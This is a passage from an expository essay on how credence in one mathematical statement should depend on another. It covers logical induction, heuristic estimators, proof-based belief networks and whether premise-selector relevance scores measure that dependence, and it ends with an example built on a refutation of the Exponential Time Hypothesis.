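Learning that A is true changes the credence in B by c/P(A), and learning that A is false changes it by −c/(1 − P(A)), where c = P(A and B) − P(A)P(B). When B is F, c is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the changes are +0.33 and −0.5. You already had the formula and knew the area of a ring, so you could have run the test yourself. You learned only the result of reasoning you hadn't done.

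### Why every theorem gets probability 1

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of learning. Yuan lists three conditions that make an assignment of probabilities to statements *coherent*: logical truths have probability 1, equivalent statements have equal probabilities, and P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). If the axioms of arithmetic also have probability 1, then so does every theorem, because every theorem is equivalent to a logical truth given those axioms.

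Two theorems A and B both have probability 1, so P(A and B) = 1 = P(A) P(B), and they are independent. Their covariance is 0, and learning A does not change the credence in B. The credence in B given that A is false is 0/0, which is undefined. RELAT_1:7 and RELAT_1:8 each follow from the other in one step, but by this standard they are as unrelated as Pythagoras's theorem and the theorem that there are infinitely many primes.

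*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a person who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of 10 per cent. This uncertainty about something that one's assumptions already settle is called *logical uncertainty*. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950.

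In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that an implication should constrain a reasoner's credences only once the reasoner has proved it. The reasoner may then hold the credence of 10 per cent until someone computes the digit. But as Garrabrant and colleagues object, this leaves open what the credences should be before the proof, when a reasoner may already suspect that two statements are linked.

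The logician Haim Gaifman's 1964 work supplies an ideal for a limited reasoner to approach, which is that the credences it would have after unlimited thought should be coherent. Gaifman also proposed that a reasoner's credence in a general statement should approach 1 as it checks more of the statement's cases, approaching all of them. No computable method can meet both demands, and logical induction meets only the first.

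### Prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices in a market. Their definition has five parts:

1. A *deductive process* publishes theorems over time. On day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a proof of at most n characters.
2. Each day, every sentence has a price between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents expresses a credence of 0.7.
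3. *Traders* are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader must compute its strategy for day n in a time that grows only polynomially with n, and the amounts it trades must vary continuously with the prices.
4. The value of a trader's cash and shares depends on which sentences are true. Each day, one calculates it for every assignment of truth values that the published theorems don't yet rule out.
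5. A trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit.

A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Once the theorem was published, the trader's possible losses would stop growing and it would gain 50 cents a day. The price therefore has to approach $1.

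A trader can also profit from a link between two sentences without knowing whether either is true. Suppose A implies B, and a share in A costs 60 cents while a share in B costs 40. The trader sells a share in A, buys one in B, and keeps the 20-cent difference. If A is true, so is B, and the two payments cancel. If A is false, the trader owes nothing and may still collect on B. To eliminate this profit, the price of B has to rise to at least about the price of A, even before anyone proves or refutes either sentence.

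Prices can reflect a link between statements even without a general proof of that link. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs at once. By day n, the prices of the three possible outputs on input n add up to about $1, even if running the program on that input would take vastly longer. The sum gets closer to $1 as n grows. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

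Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, extends this to analogies in a comment on Yuan's post. If two lists contain hard statements about different kinds of object, and the nth statements in the two lists are usually both true or both false, the prices will come to reflect this correlation. Another commenter, Mike Shulman, replied that few of the analogies mathematicians use can be written as matching lists of statements. That seems right for analogies like the one between prime numbers and prime knots, where much of the work is deciding what corresponds to what.

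Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by merging all efficient traders into one firm and limiting what each can lose. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The firm's total gain therefore stays below $1. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no trader can.

Such prices exist because the traders' strategies are continuous. For example, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" is worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the market could not settle at any price. A trader with a continuous strategy has to pass through a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

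### Conditional prices and where the guarantees stop

The credence in B given A on day n is the usual ratio,

Pₙ(B | A) = Pₙ(A and B) / Pₙ(A),

with a cap at 1. The cap is necessary because the prices may not yet respect the meaning of "and". If on day 17 "A and B" cost 12 cents and A cost 1 cent, the uncapped credence would be 1,200 per cent.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices conditional on A form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus A. One can therefore start with no axioms of arithmetic, condition on those of Peano arithmetic (PA), and get a logical inductor for PA. This result makes conditional prices a promising measure of how credences depend on A when the axioms leave A undecided.

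The theory is much less useful when both statements are theorems. Both prices approach $1, so the dependence between them shrinks to nothing, as in ordinary probability theory. For a theorem A, the price of "not A" approaches $0, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that credences conditional on "not A" are reasonable. They contrast this with a mathematician who, asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, would have said that some elliptic curves are not modular, not that 1 = 2. They see intuitive reasons to expect a logical inductor to give similar answers before the proof is found, but they have not proved that it does.

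So credence in one theorem can depend on another only at a finite time, but the guarantees concern the long run. If every price on day 23 were set to zero, the sequence would still be a logical inductor. A program also cannot calculate how long to wait. Suppose it could compute, for any sentence, a day by which the price would be within a given distance of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. The price of an unprovable sentence converges to less than $1, so for a small enough distance, it would be farther than that from $1 at some point after the computed day. The program could then decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible for a theory like PA.

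The algorithm is also far too slow to run. For each set of prices it tries, it checks every assignment of truth values to the sentences traded that day, and each extra sentence doubles the number of assignments. One also can't direct it at a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

### How much evidence bounded gaps provide

The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Garrabrant and colleagues open their paper with this example. They were tempted to raise their credence in the conjecture after Zhang's proof, and they ask by how much.

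Let T be the twin prime conjecture and Z be Zhang's theorem on bounded gaps between primes. T implies Z, so Bayes's theorem gives P(T | Z) = P(T)/P(Z). Suppose a mathematician's credence in T was 0.90 before Z was proved. If their credence in Z was 0.92, the proof raises their credence in T to 0.98. If their credence in Z was already 0.99, it raises their credence in T only to 0.91. The size of the increase depends on how likely they thought it was that gaps were bounded but there were only finitely many twin primes. Someone who had taken bounded gaps for granted should hardly change their credence in T, unless Zhang's methods suggested a way to prove it. A logical inductor would assign probabilities to all these statements, but nobody could run one long enough to get a sensible answer.

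Evidence for a general conjecture can also raise credence in a special case. Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, which characterises the three-dimensional sphere. Experts had no consensus about it until William Thurston proposed his geometrization conjecture, which covers a much wider class of three-dimensional spaces and implies Poincaré's. Thurston's evidence came from other spaces and had no direct bearing on the sphere, but a consensus formed that both conjectures were true. Grigori Perelman later proved them. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so the shift in opinion makes sense in terms of credences, although Morgan calls it paradoxical.

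### Independent until an argument shows otherwise

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a principle mathematicians often use to estimate how two facts are related. If you have estimates of P(A) and P(B) but know of no connection between A and B, you take P(A and B) to be P(A) P(B), and revise this if an argument reveals a connection. For quantities X and Y, you assume they are uncorrelated, so the average of XY is the product of their averages. Credal dependence then starts at 0, and each argument can change it.

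Their main example is the number of twin primes up to N. A random number in this range is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs. For N = 1,000,000, ln N is about 13.8 and the estimate is 5,239 pairs.

However, whether x is prime and whether x + 2 is prime are not independent. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, so it is twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by 3 lowers the probability. A random number is not divisible by 3 with probability 2/3, so the probability that neither of two independent numbers is divisible by 3 is 4/9. But neither x nor x + 2 is divisible by 3 only when x leaves remainder 2, which has probability 1/3. Each prime gives a correction of this kind.

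| Divisor | Chance that neither x nor x + 2 is divisible | Chance if independent | Correction | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| All primes | – | – | – | 1.32 |

The corrected estimate is 5,239 × 1.32, or about 6,917. It rises to 8,248 if one also accounts for smaller numbers being prime more often. The true count is 8,169.

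Learning that x is prime multiplies the chance that x + 2 is prime by 1.32, and this factor gives both the sign and the size of the credal dependence. The table also shows that a correct argument can make an estimate worse. Someone who has noticed only the argument about 2 changes their estimate of the factor from 1 to 2, which is further from 1.32. Christiano and colleagues accept that this is unavoidable, even for a good method.

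The presumption can also fail completely. Applied to x and x + 1, it gives the same N/(ln N)² prime pairs and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Assigning a probability of 1 ignored the chance that someone would find a new argument.

The factor of 1.32 describes a randomly chosen x. Two particular theorems have no similar set of cases to average over, so they need a more general method. Christiano and colleagues define a *heuristic estimator* as an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. The guess for a sum should equal the sum of the guesses for its terms, and guesses should be consistent with any proof among the arguments. Irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change a guess. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator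 with all the properties they wanted.

Two years later, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, added the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90, and proofs of all twenty give the true value of 78. Before seeing the first proof, the estimator's guess about its next estimate should also be 90, because otherwise it should have moved already. In symbols, if G is the estimator and the arguments Π′ are some of those in Π,

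G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

An estimator could satisfy this trivially by treating questions about its own output as a special case. So Christiano and colleagues also tried requiring its errors to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors over a class of problems. For one such class, products of correlated normal variables, they proved that computing a linear estimator that meets this requirement is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.

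The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where most of this work took place, has since narrowed its aim. *Competing with sampling* describes the goal ARC adopted in 2025, which is to estimate the outputs of neural networks better than one can by running them on random inputs. ARC now reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling for averages of random products. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves the goal for wide networks of a simple kind with random weights, using a method called cumulant propagation that calculates averages and correlations layer by layer. These results are progress on estimating numerical averages, but they don't provide an estimator for arbitrary pairs of mathematical statements.

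### Belief networks built from proofs

Another approach takes the links between statements from existing proofs. In *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, Viteri and DeDeo (2020) wanted to explain how people can be confident in long proofs. If each step has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a chain of 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error.

Part of their answer is that proofs are networks, in which several chains of steps can lead to the same conclusion. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, a single chain of 20 steps fails 18 per cent of the time, while the chance that two separate chains of 10 steps both fail is less than 1 per cent. The other part is that a conclusion can also be evidence for its premises. A proof of 1 + 1 = 2 from some axioms adds little to anyone's confidence that 1 + 1 = 2, but it does support the axioms.

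Viteri and DeDeo modelled this with a version of the *Ising model*, which physicists use for magnets. Each claim in a proof is a node that is either believed or disbelieved, with links to the claims it uses and the claims that use it. A believed neighbour multiplies the odds of believing the claim by e^(2β), and a disbelieved one divides them by the same factor. The constant β corresponds to an error rate per step of

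ε = 1/(1 + e^(2β)),

so an error rate of 1 per cent means a factor of 99. The simulation starts with a mild bias towards belief (75 per cent in the main runs) and repeatedly updates nodes according to their neighbours. The credence in a claim is the share of time its node spends in the believed state.

They ran the model on 48 proofs in Coq, from the Pythagorean theorem to the four-colour theorem, and on four human texts: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius on conics, Spinoza's *Ethics*, and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most of the Coq networks had between 10,000 and 30,000 nodes. Those from the human texts had a few hundred, because their authors state far fewer steps.

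As the error rate fell to very roughly 10 per cent, credence jumped from uncertainty to near certainty across most of the network. With an error rate of 1 per cent, credence in the final theorem was above 99 per cent for most of the proofs, which is higher than the reliability of any single step. It was lowest for Spinoza, at 91 per cent. It was 94 per cent for Wiles's proof, partly because Wiles doesn't mention the common lemmas each time he relies on them, so the proof's network lacks the highly connected nodes that link distant claims.

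Viteri and DeDeo compare the jump to a *phase transition*, like water freezing. The influence of one claim on another weakens with every step along a path, but the number of paths between them can grow just as fast with distance. When the two effects balance, a change in confidence in one claim can affect the whole network. Doubt can spread in the same way, though the claims in a proof also form tightly linked modules, which partly shield one another from it. Too much trust in backward reasoning can also lower confidence, because belief in the conclusion then outweighs all other evidence, including good axioms.

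In this model, a computer can estimate the credal dependence between any two claims in a proof, even when the proof has tens of thousands of steps. But the rule for combining evidence is wrong for deduction. Suppose a claim needs three premises, two believed and one disbelieved. One of the believed premises cancels the disbelieved one, and the other still gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the claim. In a real proof, one false premise breaks the argument. Viteri and DeDeo mention that one could add joint effects of premises, but leave them out for brevity. All links in a given direction also have the same strength, and every link favours agreement, so the model can't represent two statements that exclude each other.

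They present the model as an account of how people come to believe proofs, not how people should. A proof with a fatal error might produce the same jump to certainty, but they had no collection of invalid proofs to test this on.

### Causal graphs of mathematical facts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and AI, has argued for including mathematical facts in causal graphs. In Judea Pearl's standard theory, arrows run from causes to their effects, and the graph determines which events are evidence about which others. Suppose two sealed calculators on different continents are about to multiply the same two large numbers. Even someone who knows exactly how both machines work would learn the second answer from seeing the first. Neither calculator affects the other, and they share no unknown physical cause. The product is unknown and common to both, so Yudkowsky would give it its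 own node, with arrows to both displays.

This works well for one computation with physical effects. The difficulties begin when the graph has arrows between mathematical facts, with implication in the role of causation:

- *Cycles.* Pearl's graphs normally have no loops, but RELAT_1:7 and RELAT_1:8 imply each other.
- *Size.* Most interesting theories have infinitely many theorems, so the graph would be infinite.
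- *Interventions.* To find the effects of an event in Pearl's theory, one sets its value by hand, cuts the arrows that lead into it, and recalculates what lies downstream. If one sets RELAT_1:7 to false and keeps the definitions that prove it, the result is a contradiction, and it is unclear what to recalculate.

Following the order of a formal library, in which RELAT_1:7 comes first, would break the cycles. But the two theorems could have come in the other order, and a reasoner's uncertainty about them should not depend on which comes first. Undirected networks, like the ordinary Ising model, allow loops and so avoid the problem.

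The objection about interventions is serious for anyone who wants to know what would be true if a theorem were false, the question on which the proof-length conjectures failed. It is less damaging here because credal dependence concerns only what to believe after learning something, which requires conditional probabilities rather than interventions.

### What a measure of credal dependence must supply

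A workable measure would have to supply four things:

- *A sign.* "This program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" are closely related, but learning one should lower credence in the other.
- *A size.* This has to cover both possible answers. If A already has a credence of 0.99, learning that it is true can raise the credence in B by at most about 1 per cent of its value, while learning that it is false could reduce it to 0. The covariance and the two credences together give both changes.
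- *Consistency across sets of statements.* Values that are possible for each pair may be impossible together. Take three statements, each with a credence of one half. Any two of them could be certain to have opposite truth values, but all three pairs could not, because if A differs from B and B differs from C, then A agrees with C.
- *Feasible computation.* Mathlib's theorems form about 24 billion pairs. At one second per pair, a single computer would need over 770 years to compare them all. A table of probabilities for every combination of truth values is out of reach for even a hundred statements. The calculation also has to work without first proving the statements, because once a reasoner is certain of both, their credal dependence is gone.

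## Whether a relevance score measures dependence

A selector can score a whole library against a new target in about a second, without proving anything. If its scores also measured credal dependence, they would give a reasoner a cheap way to judge how far one unproved statement bears on another. The case for this has four steps:

1. With the usual contrastive loss, the ideal relevance score equals the *pointwise mutual information* between target and premise, apart from a constant for each target.
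2. Pointwise mutual information measures how much one event changes the probability of another.
3. A proof uses a premise because the truth of the premise supports the truth of the target. Statements that go together in proofs therefore also go together in truth.
4. For a reasoner who has proved neither statement, a link between their truth values is a credal dependence.

The link between the loss and mutual information is the strongest part of this argument because it is a theorem, and the step from proofs to truth is the weakest.

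### The ideal score under a contrastive loss

Pick a recorded dependency at random from the training data. Let P(p) be the probability that its premise is p, and P(p | t) the same probability given that its target is t. The pointwise mutual information is

PMI(t, p) = ln [P(p | t) / P(p)].

The score is 0 if proofs of t use p as often as other proofs do, positive if they use p more often, and negative if less often.

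LeanPremise's loss modifies one that *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced for data such as speech and images. Applied to premise selection, the paper's derivation starts with a task in which the network receives a target t and a shuffled list of candidates, and has to pick out the one candidate that came from the proof of t. That candidate is a given premise p with probability P(p | t). The others are negative examples from the proofs of random targets, so each is p with probability P(p).

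1. Suppose it was pᵢ. The probability of getting exactly this list is then P(pᵢ | t) times the product of P(pⱼ) over all the other candidates pⱼ.
2. Before looking, every place in the list is equally likely to hold the used premise. By Bayes's theorem, the chance that it is pᵢ is the product in step 1 divided by the sum of the corresponding products for all candidates. Dividing top and bottom by the product of all the P(pⱼ) turns this into [P(pᵢ | t)/P(pᵢ)] / Σ [P(pⱼ | t)/P(pⱼ)].
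3. The network's estimate of the same chance is the fraction in the contrastive loss, exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ), where sᵢ is the score of pᵢ and τ is the temperature. The average loss is lowest when the estimates equal the true chances.
4. The two fractions agree for every list only if exp(s(t, p)/τ) is proportional to P(p | t)/P(p). The factor of proportionality can depend on t but not on p, so

s(t, p)/τ = PMI(t, p) + c(t).

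The number of negative examples does not affect this result. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives the same optimum, up to an offset and a scale, for two common forms of contrastive loss.

The constant c(t) does not affect the order of the premises for one target, but it makes scores for different targets hard to compare. A score of 0.8 for one target may indicate a weaker association than a score of 0.6 for another. This is easy to repair in principle. The probabilities P(p | t) for one target add up to 1, which implies

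c(t) = ln Σ P(p) exp(s(t, p)/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole library. A program can calculate this and subtract it.

### What the negative examples do to the score

The derivation assumes that negative examples appear as often as premises appear in proofs. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, analysed training with negative examples from any distribution q. In that case the ideal score becomes

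s(t, p)/τ = ln [P(p | t) / q(p)] + c(t),

which is mutual information only if q(p) = P(p).

The library of 1,000 theorems from the section on naive Bayes shows how much this matters. Suppose each proof uses ten premises, and 65 of the theorems contain "prime". One lemma about primes is used in 20 proofs, including 15 for those 65 theorems. The commutativity of addition is used in 400 proofs, including 26 for those 65 theorems. If the network's only information about a target is that it contains "prime", the ideal scores (divided by τ and without the constant) are as follows.

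| Source of the negative examples | Lemma about primes | Commutativity of addition |
|---|---|---|
| Premises of other proofs | 2.45 | 0 |
| A quarter from other proofs, the rest at random from the library | 2.92 | 1.31 |
| All at random from the library | 3.14 | 3.69 |

Only the first row shows mutual information. Commutativity scores 0 there because theorems about primes use it exactly as often as other theorems do. In the last row, every library result is equally likely to be a negative example, so popularity still raises a premise's score and commutativity ranks first.

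The last row is the better ranking for a prover, since commutativity occurs in 40 per cent of the proofs about primes and the lemma in only 23 per cent. Exact mutual information would therefore be a poor way to choose premises. LeanPremise trains on a mixture of the two kinds of negative example, so its scores should lie between the first row and the last. Adding the random examples moved its scores away from mutual information and greatly improved its recall.

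LeanPremise also distorts the score by never counting a premise as a negative example for a target whose proof uses it. Among targets that the network cannot tell apart, this roughly replaces the probability that the premise is used with the odds. The value rises from 0.23 to 0.30 for the lemma about primes and from 0.40 to 0.67 for commutativity, which again favors common premises.

Hard negatives make the score an even worse measure of dependence, because their distribution depends on the target t. If the negatives are the unused premises that already rank highly for t, the ideal score measures how much more likely a premise is to be in the proof than its earlier rank suggested. *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) points out that the loss no longer gives a lower bound on mutual information when the negatives are arbitrary, and identifies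 a restricted class of distributions for which it still does.

The mutual information also describes groups of targets more than single targets, because the stored proof of a single target t either uses p or doesn't. A network that had memorised every proof would give each unused premise the lowest possible score, however closely related the premise was. Scores vary smoothly only because the network gives similar targets similar scores. The theorem doesn't cover every selector either. ReProver, for example, is trained with squared error, which is minimised instead by the probability of use among the pairs in its training data.

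### Use in a proof and truth

Even an exact value of the mutual information would relate only two events, that a recorded dependency has target t and that it has premise p. It would not relate the truth of t to the truth of p. Libraries contain almost no false or open statements, because a theorem is added only after the proof assistant has accepted its proof. Both statements in every training pair are true, so across these data the covariance between the truth of t and the truth of p is 0 for every pair. A selector can learn a great deal from the data about which premises proofs use, but the data contain no example of what happens to t when p is false.

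One reply is that a proof does connect truth values. Li and colleagues stress that Lean's checker certifies every dependency between theorems, so the labels are not just associations. If a proof derives t from p alone, anyone who has followed it should be at least as sure of t as of p. But this sets only a lower limit on their confidence in t. If their credence in p is 0.7, their credence in t could be anything from 0.7 to 1.

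| Credence in t | After learning that p is true | After learning that p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.97 |

The recorded dependency is the same in every row, but the rows differ in how likely t is to be true for some other reason, such as another proof. A stored proof contains no information about that likelihood.

Use also runs in one direction, whereas covariance is symmetric. The proof of RELAT_1:8 uses RELAT_1:7, and the order of the library rules out the reverse. Mutual information is symmetric in a narrower sense. It is the same whether one starts from the target t or the premise p, because P(p | t)/P(p) equals P(t | p)/P(t), but RELAT_1:7 is the premise in both fractions. If the two theorems exchanged roles, the mutual information would be minus infinity, because no recorded dependency has RELAT_1:8 as a premise for RELAT_1:7.

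LeanPremise cannot represent this difference well because it uses one encoder for targets and premises, and the cosine of two vectors doesn't depend on their order. If RELAT_1:7 and RELAT_1:8 swapped roles as target and premise, the score would stay almost the same, changing only through small differences in how LeanPremise writes out targets and premises. In this respect its design suits credal dependence better than use.

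### A score without a sign

Mutual information can be negative, but a negative value means only that proofs of t seldom use p, not that p is evidence against t. A selector's score therefore doesn't indicate whether learning p should raise or lower credence in t.

Statements about primes show how serious this is. The table shows how learning that a large random number x is prime affects the chance that a nearby number is prime, calculated with the method that Christiano and colleagues use for twin primes.

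| Statement | Its chance is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| x + 1 is prime | 0 |
| x + 2 is prime | 1.32 |
| x + 6 is prime | 2.64 |

The last factor is twice the one before it because x and x + 6 leave the same remainder when divided by 3, so if x isn't divisible by 3, neither is x + 6. The three statements differ by one digit, so an encoder would probably give them nearly the same vector and nearly the same score against "x is prime". But if x is prime, the first statement is impossible and the other two are more likely.

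Lemmas about the gaps between primes are as relevant to a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes as to a proof that there are finitely many. But anything that raises the credence in one of these statements lowers the credence in the other by the same amount. If a selector gives a lemma the same score for both statements, that score can at best measure the size of the change in credence, not its direction.

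A different kind of vector could record such conflicts. *On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) describes a way to assign beliefs to statements of first-order logic by dividing the possible worlds into mutually exclusive types and giving each type a probability. The beliefs allow a form of Bayesian updating, and equivalent statements can have different probabilities until the reasoner discovers the equivalence. In the associated vector space, statements that exclude each other are perpendicular. A relevance encoder would probably place a statement and its negation close together, because they have the same subject and often need the same lemmas. Huang's method is only a thought experiment, because its memory use grows faster than exponentially with the number of nested quantifiers.

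### Facts that everyone already believes

A reasoner's credence in the commutativity of addition is 1 or negligibly less, so learning that it is true changes no other credence. Even if that credence were 0.999999, the statement's covariance with any other statement could be at most one in a million. Yet many proofs use commutativity, and most practical selectors will score it highly for targets in arithmetic. The extreme case is the fact that everything equals itself, which is among the most cited in Mathlib even though it gives a reasoner no information.

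Designers of selectors have noticed part of this problem. Zhu and colleagues removed their 479 basic facts of logic because the selector would otherwise keep recommending theorems that are technically relevant but never useful to the hammer. But they judged each fact by whether the hammer needed it, not by whether anyone was uncertain about it.

The objection applies to the rest of the library too. A reasoner who accepts Lean's checker has a credence of about 1 in every theorem of Mathlib, so no premise that a selector can offer changes any of the reasoner's credences. The scores could be informative only for a reasoner who hasn't seen the library, or for statements outside it. Someone could run a selector on two open conjectures, since an encoder accepts any text, but the score would still predict whether a proof of the first would cite the second, because that is what the selector learned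 to predict from proved theorems.

### Two consequences of one hypothesis

Some of the strongest credal dependences connect statements that never occur in each other's proofs. Let h be a hypothesis with a credence of 0.5 that implies both a and b. If h is false, a and b each hold with probability 0.2, independently of each other. Then

P(a) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and P(b) is the same,

P(a and b) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52,

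P(a | b) = 0.52/0.6 = 0.87.

Learning that b is true raises the credence in a from 0.6 to 0.87, because b is evidence for h. Learning that b is false refutes h and lowers the credence in a to 0.2. The covariance of a and b is 0.52 − 0.36 = 0.16.

Suppose someone later proves h, and then proves a and b from it. The library will contain arrows from a and b to h, but none between a and b. In training, b counts as a result that a's proof doesn't use, so it may serve as a negative example for a, which pushes their vectors apart. Measured by use, a is no more closely related to b than to a theorem on another subject.

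The geometry of the vectors partly counteracts this. If a and b each have a cosine of 0.9 with h, each is about 26 degrees from h, so they are at most 52 degrees apart and their own cosine is at least 0.62. An encoder like LeanPremise's therefore has to give a and b a fairly high score, whatever the training pairs contain. But with a temperature of 0.05, a drop from 0.9 to 0.62 divides the estimated ratio by about 270. The same bound also applies when h is a popular fact. Two unrelated theorems that both score 0.9 with the commutativity of addition have a cosine of at least 0.62, although neither is evidence for the other.

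### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need, provides a real example of a hypothesis with many consequences. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each on at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 0. A stronger version, SETH, makes a similar claim about conditions on more variables. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted both with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every fixed c above 0, and published a proof in Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by an internal Claude model and also formalised in Lean.

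Computer scientists had used both hypotheses as evidence. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow conceded that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like SETH. But he argued that researchers were unlikely to disprove them soon, so the assumptions were evidence that certain problems are extremely difficult. One such problem is computing edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string of letters into another, in much less than quadratic time.

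The refutation corresponds to learning that h is false, which lowers the credence in a from 0.6 to 0.2 in the example above. It also makes a and b independent, so learning b no longer changes the credence in a. But a may still be true. Fortnow makes the same point in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) about results derived from ETH and SETH, which aren't false just because the hypotheses are.

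How much credence a consequence should lose depends on details that a list of dependencies omits.

| Statement | What had supported it | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| To find the largest set of mutually connected points (a clique) in a network of n points takes exponential time in n | ETH | false |
| To find two perpendicular vectors among n vectors takes about n² steps | SETH | unsupported by SETH, but perhaps true |

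The first statement is false because a clique problem translates into 3-SAT with only a fixed multiple of n variables. One variable for each point records whether it belongs to the clique, and a few more per point count the members. The new algorithm therefore also solves the clique problem in less than exponential time. No such translation is known for the second statement.

The new algorithm also doesn't lead to a faster one for the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through n cities. According to Fortnow, translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. All these problems have well-known connections to 3-SAT, which a selector would probably rate as highly relevant. But how much the refutation affects each problem depends on the size of its translation into 3-SAT.

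Expectations about what actual computers can solve should hardly change. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version of the algorithm with the best proven bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions, and no computer could store a larger input. Someone who believed that ETH was true and that large 3-SAT problems are hard in practice should give up ETH but keep most of their confidence that these problems are hard in practice.

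A library would not record any of this. It would contain a theorem of the form "if ETH holds, then finding cliques takes exponential time", which would still be true after the refutation, with the same proof and recorded dependencies. A selector trained on those dependencies would give the same scores as before, even though the credence in the theorem's conclusion had fallen to 0. The refutation would even provide a trivial new proof of the theorem, since a false hypothesis implies anything.

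Selectors also have little material of this kind to learn from. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) explains why results about complexity classes are hard to formalise. One short classical proof relies on the fact that a fast computation stays fast when combined with a few simple operations on strings of bits. Fortnow thought this so obvious that he left it out of his earlier account of the proof, but he calls it very complicated to formalise in Lean. The training data for a selector trained on a library would therefore include long proofs of facts that nobody doubts, and few of the conjectures that experts are unsure about.

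### Scores as a guide to possible links

Despite these objections, a relevance score can suggest which pairs of statements a reasoner should examine, even if it doesn't measure dependence. A reasoner using the presumption of independence still has to notice which statements are connected, and this is often the hard part. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the 105 number theory problems that Wikipedia listed as unsolved in 2022. A selector could direct the search for such arguments, and a slower method could then work out the sign and size of each dependence.

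If a selector proposed 32 premises for each theorem in Mathlib, there would be about seven million pairs to examine. At one second each, this would take 82 days, compared with over 770 years for all pairs.

However, the shortlist would need more than likely premises. In the example with h, it would pair a with h and b with h but could easily omit the pair of a and b. One remedy is to add pairs of targets that share a high-scoring premise, giving less weight to premises that many targets share. This would add the pair of a and b while leaving out most pairs connected only by the commutativity of addition. It would still miss links that the selector doesn't detect. LeanPremise's first 32 suggestions omit more than a quarter of the recorded dependencies, and nobody knows what share of credal dependences they would omit.

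A more ambitious proposal uses the scores to draw the arrows of a belief network and gets the strengths of those arrows from another source. Viteri and DeDeo took only the arrows of their network from proofs. If a selector supplied the arrows instead, the method would extend to statements that have no proofs yet.

The right arrows between a, b and h show that a and b are connected through h, but not how strongly. If a and b each had a probability of 0.5 when h is false, rather than 0.2, the arrows would be the same, but learning b would raise the credence in a only from 0.75 to 0.83, less than a third of the earlier increase. The network needs the probability of each consequence both with and without the hypothesis, and a relevance score provides neither. A person or a language model could estimate these probabilities, but the measure of dependence would then come mostly from the estimates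 rather than the relevance score.

### An experiment that could decide the question

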